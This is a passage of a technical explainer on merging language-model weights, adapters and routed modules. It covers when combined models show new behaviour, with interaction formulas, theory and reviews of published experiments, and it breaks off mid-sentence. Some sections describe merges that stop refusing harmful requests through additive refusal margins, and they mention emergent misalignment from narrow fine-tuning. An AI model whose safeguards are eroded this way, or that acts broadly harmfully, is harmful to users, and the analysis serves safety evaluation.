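# New behaviour from combining model components: merged weights, adapters and routed modules

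## What gets combined, and what counts as new behaviour

Model merging builds one neural network out of several existing ones by arithmetic on their weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network outputs, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights of two networks of the same shape can add them, average them or combine them by a more elaborate rule, then run the result as a single network. Merging needs no extra training data and little or no optimisation, as Crisostomi (2026) points out in *Model Merging*. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes a free library that can merge language models on a laptop with no graphics processor. A related practice, routing, keeps the pieces separate and switches between them while the system runs.

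People usually combine model components to get one model with the skills of several. Sometimes the combined model also does something that none of its components did, such as solving a problem they all failed to solve, losing a skill, or complying with a harmful request they all refused. How common this appears depends a good deal on what counts as new.

### Base models, parts and adapters

Everything starts from a base model, a general model that somebody has already trained at great expense. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, then the task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, is the difference:

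$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

A task vector $\tau_t$ lists the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. Adding it to the base model with a multiplier, $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau_t$, gives the fine-tuned model when $\lambda = 1$ and a milder version of it when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A negative $\lambda$ moves the model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues used this to make a language model less toxic, subtracting the task vector of a copy they had fine-tuned on toxic comments.

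Ordinary fine-tuning leaves its user with a second model as large as the original. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoids this. It freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and the adapted matrix is

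$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

with $\alpha$ a constant that sets the strength. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for one version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. The user can fold the product into $W_0$ for good, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another between requests. For merging purposes the scaled product is simply the task vector of that matrix (adding the thin factors of two adapters, instead of their products, brings in extra terms).

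Here, a part is one fine-tuned model, adapter or module before it is combined with others. A composed system is the base model with two or more parts merged into it or routed between. The parts need a common base because merging pairs each weight in one model with the weight at the same position in the other. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that two networks trained from separate random starts order their internal units arbitrarily, so the pairing would match unrelated weights.

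### The merging rules

The simplest rule is the weighted sum, or task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a merge coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one shared value, while the formula in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) allows a separate one for each part. Whoever merges the parts has to choose the coefficients, usually by trying several values on held-out data. The same two parts merged with different coefficients are different composed systems, so test results for one may not hold for the other.

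Averaging the fine-tuned weights is the special case of the sum above in which each of the $n$ parts has coefficient $1/n$, so an average of two models contains each part's changes at half strength. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged many models that they had fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings. Their "greedy" version adds a model to the average only if doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out data.

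Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, much as the midpoint of a chord lies inside the circle. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows the arc instead. With $\Omega$ the angle between the two weight vectors and $m$ the mixing share,

$$\text{SLERP}(\theta_A, \theta_B; m) = \frac{\sin((1-m)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(m\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

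Song and Zheng write that the result keeps a constant magnitude, which is true only if both vectors start with the same magnitude; the version in *SimMerge* (2026) normalises each layer first. For models with a common base, SLERP may matter less than its geometry suggests. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that $\Omega$ is tiny, and the two fractions then reduce to $1-m$ and $m$, which is ordinary averaging. SLERP also takes only two models at a time. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to merge pairs repeatedly, and a generalisation called Multi-SLERP. If each step of repeated merging mixes half and half, the last model added counts for about as much as all the earlier ones together.

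TIES (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023, *TIES-Merging*) is designed to stop the parts from cancelling each other. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the default recipe) and resets the rest to zero. Then it chooses one sign for every weight, averages only the remaining changes that have that sign, and adds the result, scaled by a coefficient, to the base model. The chosen sign is the one with the larger total change, even if fewer parts share it, although Song and Zheng call this step majority voting. Suppose three parts change one weight by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.2. The positive changes total 0.5 and the negative ones 0.4 in size, so the sign is positive and the merged change is +0.5 before scaling, even though two of the three changes are negative. Plain averaging would have given about +0.03.

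DARE (drop and rescale), described by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models are Super Mario*, randomly drops each change with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected value of every change the same. At $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The resulting task vectors can then be combined using any of the other rules. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models kept nearly all of their performance after losing 90% or even 99% of their changes, provided that the changes were small (within about 0.002). The method failed when long further pre-training had increased the changes to about 0.03. Because the changes are dropped at random, two people who follow the same DARE recipe get different models unless they also use the same random seed.

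### Routing

A merge happens once, and the same fixed weights then process every input. With routing, the choice of modules can change from one input to another. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) describes routers that choose once for a whole task, once for each question, or again for each word piece the model generates. A router may pick a whole model or make a different choice at every layer. It may use one module or all of them, and it may mix their outputs or their weights. Mixing weights separately for each question makes routing harder to distinguish from merging, since the system then performs a small merge for every input.

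*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) reports that routing consistently outperformed merging. For new behaviour, however, how finely the router chooses between parts matters more than this advantage. If it sends each question to one whole part, the system gives the answer that part would have given alone. Such a system can beat each of its parts on a test by sending medical questions to the medical part and coding questions to the coding part, but it cannot solve a question that no part solves. A system that switches between modules from layer to layer or from word to word can, at least in principle, solve questions that none of its modules solves alone.

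### New compared with what?

Behaviour counts as new if the composed system shows it and neither the base model nor any part does when tested with the same questions, prompts and scoring. This definition is demanding, and published comparisons often cover only some of it. To see why that matters, suppose a composed system made of two parts solves 62 questions on a 100-question test.

| Compared with | Questions solved | The composed system (62) | Explanation that a lead would exclude |
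|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | leads | The base model could already do this |
| Better of the two parts | 40 | leads | One part alone accounts for the score |
| Everything the parts solve between them | 50 | leads by 12 or more | The merge only pooled existing successes |
| Jointly trained model | 70 | trails | Training on both datasets would do as well |

The base model seems the easiest to beat, and researchers sometimes leave it out of the comparison. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with a chat model, both descended from Llama 2, and the averaged and SLERP versions beat both parents on all six tests, but they did not include Llama 2 itself. The merged models may have improved simply because averaging halves each parent's changes, which moves the model back towards the base and may undo damage from fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks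 abilities the base model already has, because dropping 90% of the changes made by fine-tuning does little harm, while dropping 10% of the full fine-tuned weights ruins the model. This shows that the model depends heavily on the base weights, but hardly that fine-tuning never teaches anything. A base model can also fail a question merely because it ignores the required answer format, so a combined model's success on that question is weak evidence of new behaviour.

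A combined model has to be compared with all of its parts. Yu and colleagues report that merging an instruction-following model with a code model gave a 19.57% improvement over the code model on a programming test. That gain would be little evidence of new behaviour if the instruction-following model already did as well as the merged model on the same problems.

A merged model can outscore each of its components just by pooling what they already solve. For example, if one component solves 40 questions and the other solves a partly different 35, a merge that keeps most of both sets could outscore each of them without solving any question that both had failed. Total scores can't rule this out, so identifying new successes requires comparing results question by question.

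Comparing a composed system with a jointly trained model, meaning one model trained on the data of all the parts together, helps identify where a behaviour comes from. A composed system can perform worse than the jointly trained model and still show new behaviour. If joint training produces the same behaviour, the likely source is the mixture of data, and merging is a way to get it with little compute. If joint training does not produce it, the merging itself may be the source. The choice of comparison can also change the verdict, as in an example from Ilharco and colleagues. They built a classifier of Yelp reviews from three task vectors without using any labelled Yelp data. It scored 93.0%, above the 92.3% of a model fine-tuned on labelled Amazon reviews but below the 93.4% of a model trained directly on labelled Yelp reviews.

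### The interaction formula

A separate question is whether the parts gain more together than their separate gains would add up to. The interaction measures this:

$$I = \text{score}(1{+}2) - \text{score}(1) - \text{score}(2) + \text{score}(\text{base})$$

The base score comes back in at the end because each part's score already contains it, so subtracting both parts removes it twice. On the invented test, part 1 solves 40 questions and part 2 solves 35, against 20 for the base model. Part 1 therefore adds 20 and part 2 adds 15, which predicts a total of 55. The composed system solves 62, so

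$$I = 62 - 40 - 35 + 20 = +7$$

and the result is superadditive. (Seven points on 100 questions is thin evidence. If the errors in the four scores were independent, the standard error of $I$ would be about nine points.)

A positive interaction does not prove that the system solved anything new. In the table's example, the two parts have 25 successes in common, which gives 40 + 35 − 25 = 50 questions that at least one part solves. If they shared only 8, because each had forgotten different things that the base model knew, that total would be 67, and it could include all 62 questions that the composed system solves. The interaction would still be +7. Nor does a negative interaction rule out new successes. A composed system that solves 45 questions, including six that neither the base model nor either part solves, has an interaction of −10.

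High scores distort the formula too. With a base score of 60 and two parts at 85, the separate gains predict 110 out of 100, so even a perfect composed system gets an interaction of −10. A less obvious problem is that a merge with coefficients of 0.4 contains weakened parts, while score(1) and score(2) normally come from parts at full strength. Wortsman and colleagues plotted accuracy on the plane through a base model and two fine-tuned versions of it, and the best point was not at any of the three models. One part alone may therefore score higher at reduced strength than at full strength, so anyone who wants to attribute a gain to the combination should also test the weakened parts alone.

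Wortsman and colleagues use a related measure, the "interpolation advantage", which is the accuracy of the averaged model minus the average of the two accuracies. It is a far easier test to pass. If the invented system were an average of its parts, its interpolation advantage would be 62 − 37.5 = 24.5 points, and the version that solves only 45 questions would still get 7.5.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

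Writers on merging use "emergent" to cover several of these things. Song and Zheng, for instance, use it for any effect of adding task vectors that a simple linear account does not predict. It helps to separate four meanings, because each needs different evidence.

- **A new success on single questions.** The composed system solves a question that the base model and every part fail. The evidence is the record of individual answers, ideally over repeated runs, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes get lucky.
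- **A superadditive score.** The interaction is above zero. This is a statement about totals and, as the invented test shows, it can come without any new success.
- **A lost ability or safeguard.** The composed system fails at something that a part could do, or complies with requests that a part refused. Such a loss is not always new behaviour in the strict sense. If a merge of a chat model and a medical model stops refusing, and their common base is a raw model that nobody ever trained to refuse, the merge may only have fallen back to the base. When the base model and all the parts refuse and the composed system complies, the behaviour is new.
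- **An untrained side effect that one part already had.** Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model broadly harmful, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. The word "emergent" here refers to the step from narrow training to broad behaviour inside a single model. A merge can carry the effect along, dilute it or make it worse, but if the part shows it when tested alone, the combination did not create it.

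## Theory: why adding weights does not simply add behaviours

Merging adds weights, but a network multiplies weights across layers, so the parts' effects on its output need not add up. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each and computes $y = w_2 w_1 x$. Suppose part 1 changes only $w_1$, by $a$, and part 2 changes only $w_2$, by $b$. The merged network computes $(w_2 + b)(w_1 + a)x$, and expanding the brackets gives an interaction term, $abx$, that neither part produces alone.

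### The second-order term

The same thing happens in a network of any size. For a fixed input, let $f(\theta)$ be one number that the network computes, such as the logit of a word (the raw score that the network turns into a probability). Close to the base model, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(\theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(\theta_0) + g^\top\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^\top H\tau$$

where $g$ holds the first derivatives of $f$ and $H$ the second derivatives, that is, how much the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves. For a merge, $\tau = \tau_1 + \tau_2$, and the last term becomes

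$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tau_1^\top H\tau_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_2^\top H\tau_2 + \tau_1^\top H\tau_2$$

In the interaction formula, the base output, the slopes and each part's own curvature all cancel, which leaves

$$I \approx \tau_1^\top H\tau_2$$

This is an approximation, because the expansion drops everything beyond second order. An exact version exists for any twice-differentiable network. It replaces $H$ at the base model with its average over all the points $\theta_0 + s\tau_1 + t\tau_2$ with $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1. With merge coefficients, the approximation becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2\,\tau_1^\top H\tau_2$, so halving both coefficients halves the first-order effects of the parts and quarters their interaction. (The term also grows with the length of each task vector, which is one reason why a size imbalance between parts matters.)

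The second-order term vanishes when $H\tau_2$ is perpendicular to $\tau_1$. People who merge models often check whether the cosine between the two task vectors is zero, which is the simpler condition $\tau_1^\top\tau_2 = 0$. The two conditions are equivalent only if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. In the two-weight network with $x = 1$, the task vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of zero and an interaction of 1, while two copies of $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 1 and no interaction. Adapters trained on different layers always have a cosine of zero but can still interact.

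Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested how well the cosine predicts loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, separately on six image-classification tasks, then added each task vector at a strength of 0.4 to the models for the other tasks. Across the 30 ordered pairs, the cosine correlated at only 0.12 with the loss of accuracy, while a forecast made from the network's derivatives correlated at 0.75.

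That forecast worked only when Hidekel and Raviv took the derivative at the fine-tuned model that was about to receive the update. The predicted direction then closely matched the actual change in the logits, with a mean cosine of 0.95 at a strength of 0.2. When they took the derivative at the base model, the cosine fell to 0.12. The difference between the two derivatives reflects how much one task vector has altered the effect of the other, which is what $\tau_1^\top H\tau_2$ measures. In these vision models, then, the interaction is too large to treat as a small correction to an additive rule. In smaller trials with LoRA language models, the derivative at the base model kept some of its value. Most of the change in the derivative came within about 50 training steps, when the weights had covered a fifth of their final distance. If $H$ were constant, the derivative would keep changing in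 proportion to the distance, so the second-order formula at the base model is probably a poor guide to the size of interactions between fully trained parts.

The formula also does not show whether the parts will help or hurt each other. *DisTaC* (2025) applies the same kind of expansion to the loss and finds that the cross term can have either sign, even if the loss is assumed to curve upwards in every direction. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) instead expands around each fine-tuned model and derives an upper bound on the loss that merging adds. The bound is proven, but it includes a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance between the fine-tuned and merged models, so it is informative mainly when the merged model stays close to the fine-tuned ones.

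Crisostomi treats task vectors as approximate gradients. After one step of gradient descent on a whole dataset, the task vector is the negative gradient of that task's loss times the learning rate, so adding two such vectors gives exactly one step of joint training on the sum of the two losses. With more steps, the equality breaks down because each model's gradients are computed at weights the other never reaches.

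A large interaction does not necessarily cause a merge to fail. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, merged LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and calculated the four-way difference exactly at every layer. Removing this difference from the network's internal states in the collapsed merges restored none of the lost performance. Zhu concludes that the damage came from the separate effects of the parts. This is consistent with the algebra, because if part 2 alone wrecks an ability, a perfectly additive merge wrecks it too. The measurement is sensitive to numerical precision because the interaction is a small difference between four large numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding accounted for 75–90% of what Zhu at first took to be the interaction that each layer created.

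### Weight disentanglement

For a merge to keep every skill intact, each task vector has to leave the other tasks' inputs alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no overlap between tasks. The condition is

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

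where $\alpha_t$ is the merge coefficient. On these inputs, this is stricter than zero interaction. An additive merge may let part 2 shift the outputs on task 1's inputs, as long as the shift is the same with or without part 1. Disentanglement forbids the shift altogether. It doesn't require the network to be linear in its weights, however.

For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the departure from this ideal as

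$$\xi(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_t}\big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of task $t$'s inputs and "dist" is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. If merging changes the prediction on 6% of task 1's images and 4% of task 2's, the error is 0.10. The measure ignores whether a change was for the better, so an image that only the merged model classifies correctly also counts as an error. A perfectly disentangled classifier could never show new behaviour on a single input, apart from the effect of running a part at reduced strength, because it always acts like one part or like the base model.

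Real models fall somewhat short of this. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks and added the task vectors. With the smallest version of CLIP, the merged model averaged 71.4% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the base model, and kept 76.5% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. With the largest version, the merged model kept 88.8%. On the pairs of tasks they plotted, the disentanglement error was low in a small region around the base model and rose once both coefficients passed 1.

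Linearity is not the whole explanation for why task vectors can be added in CLIP. If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that the network was practically linear in them, replacing the network with its first-order expansion at the base model would barely change the merge's accuracy. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this with the same task vectors, average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. When they fine-tuned the linearised network directly, the merge reached 76.5% and kept 85.4% of the separate models' accuracy. Task vectors cannot interact in a linearised network, so the missing 15% must come from vectors that shift each other's outputs additively or from coefficients that weaken them. This is consistent with what Zhu found in collapsed merges of language models.

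Disentanglement seems to require pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the separate models reached 48.5%, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that weight disentanglement comes from task-feature specialisation in the base model, meaning that different tasks rely on different columns of each weight matrix. If the network is linear in its weights, disentanglement between tasks $t$ and $j$ reduces to $\tau_j^\top J(x) = 0$ for every input $x$ of task $t$, where $J(x)$ is the derivative of the output at the base model. Liu and colleagues prove that specialisation is sufficient for this condition. They also prove that it makes the columns used by different tasks perpendicular, so perpendicular columns result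 from specialisation and don't themselves cause disentanglement. Both proofs are for a simplified network, and Liu and colleagues concede that full specialisation rarely holds. The condition also relies on the derivative at the base model, which Hidekel and Raviv found nearly useless for CLIP.

Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles with one another. On the largest CLIP model, the merge then kept 100.08% of the separate models' accuracy, which they interpreted as almost no interference. The results for the smallest model suggest another explanation, that the penalty made the separate models less accurate. Its merged accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 73.4%, while the share of accuracy kept rose from 77.6% to 93.9%. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept puts the separate models' average accuracy at roughly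 91% without the penalty and 78% with it.

### Synergy

If a part leaves the other tasks alone, it can't help with them either. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyMerge*, argue that merging should aim for synergy, where adding one task vector lowers the loss on another task:

$$L_j(\theta_0 + \tau_i) < L_j(\theta_0)$$

The inequality involves only one part, so it describes what machine-learning researchers usually call transfer. A composed system can have a lot of synergy in this sense and still have zero interaction, because the interaction formula already includes the full effect of each part alone.

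Jung and colleagues argue that synergy makes merges better. They assume that averaging two models' weights approximately averages their outputs, and that the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy is. The merged loss on task $j$ is then at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}L_j(\theta_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_j(\theta_j)$, and this upper bound falls if model $i$ does better on task $j$. Their proposition also claims that the merged loss itself will fall, which doesn't follow from a fall in its upper bound. Their evidence is more persuasive. Across 20 image tasks, they paired each task's classifier with other tasks' encoders, and the resulting accuracy correlated at 0.863 with accuracy after pairwise averaging.

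Their method also does more than add weights, because it tunes the merge coefficients and one layer on unlabelled test images, using the separate models' predictions as labels. On eight tasks it scored 90.1%, far above the 69.1% of plain task arithmetic but slightly below the separate models' average of 90.5%. On 20 tasks it fell further behind the separate models, scoring 88.6% against their 90.4%. The merged model corrected some of the separate models' mistakes, but on average it made more new mistakes than it corrected.

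### Adding LoRA factors instead of products

With LoRA adapters, the order of operations can create new terms in the weights themselves, before any curvature comes in. In an adapter's product $BA$, $A$ reads certain directions of the input and $B$ writes the result into certain directions of the output. The sum of two adapters is $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. Somebody who adds the thin matrices first and multiplies afterwards gets

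$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two products connect what one adapter reads to what the other writes, and neither adapter contains them. (Works that write an adapter as $BA^\top$ call them $B_1A_2^\top$ and $B_2A_1^\top$.) A case with rank 1 and a 2 by 2 matrix makes this visible. Let adapter 1 read the first input and write to the first output, and let adapter 2 do the same with the second:

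$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\; A_1 = (1\;\;0),\qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\; A_2 = (0\;\;1)$$

$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, adapter 1 adds $(1, 0)$ to the output and adapter 2 adds nothing. The sum of products also adds $(1, 0)$, but summing the factors before multiplying them gives $(1, 1)$, so this input now triggers adapter 2's output too.

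The cross terms are also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both $B_2$ and $A_2$ leaves their product, and therefore adapter 2's behaviour, unchanged. But it also reverses the sign of both cross terms, so the off-diagonal entries of the merged matrix become $-1$. Two people could therefore start with adapters that behave identically and end up with different merged models.

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compares the two orders and reports that adding the factors separately typically lowers average performance by more than 10%. The problem is common in federated learning, where many clients train adapters on their own data and a server averages them. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross products "chimeric" because no client could have learned the adaptations they represent, and it proves a lower bound on the resulting error. With ten clients, averaging the factors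 produces 90 cross products alongside the ten real ones and gives each real product a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10.

### Additive scores and decision thresholds

New behaviour can appear even when the parts' effects on the logits simply add. Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request when its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. In the base model, the refusal score is higher by 1.0, and each of two parts lowers that margin by 0.6.

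| | Base model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Behaviour if the model takes the higher score | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies |
| Chance of refusing if it samples | 73% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The margin is additive, since $-0.2 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 1.0 = 0$. Yet the base model and both parts refuse, while the composed system complies. If a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the interaction in behaviour is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. Most published scores count outcomes like these, so an interaction in accuracy or refusals doesn't imply that the parts interacted inside the network.

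The last row treats the margin as the log-odds of refusing. With sampling, the probability of refusal declines gradually instead of switching abruptly, and the interaction in probability is only about −0.02. A tester who recorded only refusals would have seen nothing wrong, but one who measured margins would have been warned in advance, because each part alone removed more than half of the base model's margin. With merge coefficients of 0.5, assuming that the effects shrink in proportion, the margin is 0.4 and the system still refuses. It starts to comply when the shared coefficient passes about 0.83. The cause can also be spread over more parts. If four parts each lower the margin by 0.3, any three together leave it at 0.1, and only the full set lowers it below zero.

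The same arithmetic can produce new successes. If the right answer scores 1.0 below a wrong one and each part raises its score by 0.6, only the merged model, which raises it by 1.2, answers correctly.

These numbers are invented, but in CLIP small shifts in the logits do account for most changed predictions. At a strength of 0.2, Hidekel and Raviv's straight-line forecast of the logits caught 82% of the images whose predicted class changed. Only about 1% of predictions changed, even though the derivative at the base model gave the wrong direction for the logits' movement. A classifier can therefore look well disentangled by its predictions even when its logits interact strongly.

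### Adding weights and adding log-probabilities

Another way to combine language models is to run all of them and add up their outputs at every word. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, use the rule

$$\log \hat p = \log p_b + \sum_i (\log p_i - \log p_b) - \log Z$$

where $p_b$ is the base model's probability for the next word, $p_i$ is that of part $i$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rule has the same form as task arithmetic, with log-probabilities in place of weights. For two parts it amounts to adding the logits, $f_1 + f_2 - f_0$, since the constants disappear when the result is normalised. At full strength, this sum is what a weight merge would produce if its interaction were zero. Merging weights therefore approximates adding log-probabilities to the extent that the interaction in the logits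 is small. The two are identical if the logits are linear in the weights. With a coefficient $\lambda$ below 1 there is a second discrepancy, of about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\tau^\top H\tau$ for each part, because a part at half strength doesn't have exactly half its effect.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the rule works if each part differs from the base model only at its own positions in the text. Their toy example has one part that replaces every A with B, another that replaces every C with D, and a base model that copies its input. Wherever a part agrees with the base model, its term in the sum is zero, so at most one part is active at any position. The composed system makes both replacements. A second theorem lets the active skill depend on what the model has written so far, provided that no two skills ever apply at the same step. (Joining two facts inside a single step is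 a different problem, which these theorems leave aside.)

This is new behaviour without interference, because the composed system fully transforms a text that contains both A and C, and neither part does so alone. A language model can show new behaviour even when its parts are perfectly disentangled, since it makes a decision at every word and one answer can draw on several parts in turn. A classifier cannot, because it makes only one decision per input. The theorems are exact under their assumptions, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice, and they leave open why pre-training would produce them even approximately.

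Kumar and colleagues tried the rule on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with one part for mathematics and one for code. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the composed system scored 30.5%, against 3.7% for the base model, 24.4% for the code part and 13.4% for the mathematics part. The composed system beat every component, but the interaction is $30.5 - 24.4 - 13.4 + 3.7 = -3.6$ points, because the mathematics part alone had already improved on the base model by almost ten points. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the composed system scored 41.2%, nine points below the mathematics part. With more than two parts, text quality fell sharply, which they attribute to unstable behaviour around the marker that ends an answer.

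### Why gains shrink as experts are added

Adding weights does not simply add behaviours, partly because the number of pairs that can interact grows faster than the number of parts. With $n$ parts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten parts have 45. This number grows roughly with the square of $n$, and if every part keeps a fixed coefficient, the interaction terms do not shrink to compensate. Averaging limits their total by multiplying each pair's term by $1/n^2$, but it also multiplies each part's own contribution by $1/n$.

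Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, look for a formal limit. They model the weights of $n$ LoRA adapters, or experts, as normally distributed with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two. The variance of a weighted average, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1, is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{merged}} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i^2\Big)$$

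With equal coefficients, the sum of squared coefficients is $1/n$, so the variance falls towards $\sigma^2\rho$ as experts are added. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, it is 0.6 with two experts, 0.4 with four and 0.28 with ten. If each new expert must lower the variance by at least $\Delta$, Wang and colleagues derive a limit of $n \le \sigma^2(1-\rho)/\Delta$. This limit is much too high, because the $n$-th expert lowers the variance by only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(n(n-1))$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, their formula allows 80 experts, but the tenth already lowers the variance by less than $\Delta$. More importantly, the derivation is about the variance of the weights, and Wang and colleagues assume that the result carries over to performance.

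A second theorem describes the room available to the merged weights as a width proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is here the curvature of the loss in the $i$-th direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that each expert adds less width than the one before, because a square root grows more slowly as the sum increases. This holds if the curvatures are about equal. But they also say that later experts occupy flatter directions, where $1/\lambda_i$ is larger, and the width added by each expert can then grow. For example, curvatures of 1, 1/4 and 1/25 give widths in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 5.5 for one, two and three experts.

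Their experiments do show gains levelling off. GENOME, which searches for good merges, scored 11.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems with two adapters, 15.8% with four and 15.4% with ten. Model Swarms, another search method, followed the same pattern on those problems, but it achieved its best average on a test of recognising emotions in dialogue with all ten adapters. When Wang and colleagues merged science, finance and medical adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the physics scores was still rising slightly with the fifth adapter. Four or six adapters is probably the point where these particular methods stopped gaining much, rather than a general limit.

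## Experiments in which a merged model solves what its parts did not

Most evidence that merged models solve new problems consists of total scores rather than question-by-question results. A 2024 experiment with mathematics and code shows how much this difference can matter.

### Mathematics and code on GSM-Hard

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a task that needs two separate skills, so in *LoRA Soups* they chose GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school word problems with awkwardly large numbers. In one, Grandma Jones bakes 5 apple pies, cuts each into 425,558 pieces and has 14 pieces left after her guests have eaten. Working out what to calculate is easy, but a small language model is likely to get the multiplication wrong, so it writes a short Python function for a computer to run.

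The base model was Llama-7B. Prabhakar and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on worked mathematics problems and another on general programming exercises. They then added the two adapters' products, with separate merge coefficients for every layer, and set those coefficients in a short extra training run on a small sample of both datasets. The four scores were:

| | Without the code adapter | With the code adapter |
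|---|---|---|
| Without the mathematics adapter | 5.91% | 8.04% |
| With the mathematics adapter | 14.18% | 21.11% |

The interaction is 21.11 − 8.04 − 14.18 + 5.91 = 4.8 points. Treating the four runs as independent gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the result is probably not due to the particular choice of test questions. This standard error does not cover variation between training runs. Prabhakar and colleagues repeated the merge with three random seeds and got 21.63 ± 1.07, but they report only one score for each of the other models.

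They call the improvement "super-linear" and report it relative to the base model's score: 257% for the merge, against 36% for code alone and 140% for mathematics alone. These percentages look more dramatic than the scores because the base model scores only 5.91. The merge's gain exceeds the sum of the other two by 81 percentage points, and 81% of 5.91 is the same 4.8 points.

Joint training on both datasets gave 18.8%, using a single adapter with twice the rank to keep the number of trained weights equal. The merge scored 2.3 points higher, but that is only about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence that merging beat joint training is weaker than the evidence that the two adapters gained more together than separately.

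### How many of the successes must be new

Prabhakar and colleagues go further and infer that at least 5% of the problems were solved by the merged model but by neither part. They reason that the mathematics part solves about 8% more problems than the base model and the code part about 2% more, so together the two parts cover at most 16%, while the merged model solves 21%. The inference depends entirely on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that neither part lost a problem that the base model had solved.

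A more general bound needs only the overlap between the parts. If the parts solve $|A|$ and $|B|$ questions, of which they have $|A \cap B|$ in common, and the merged model solves $|M|$, then

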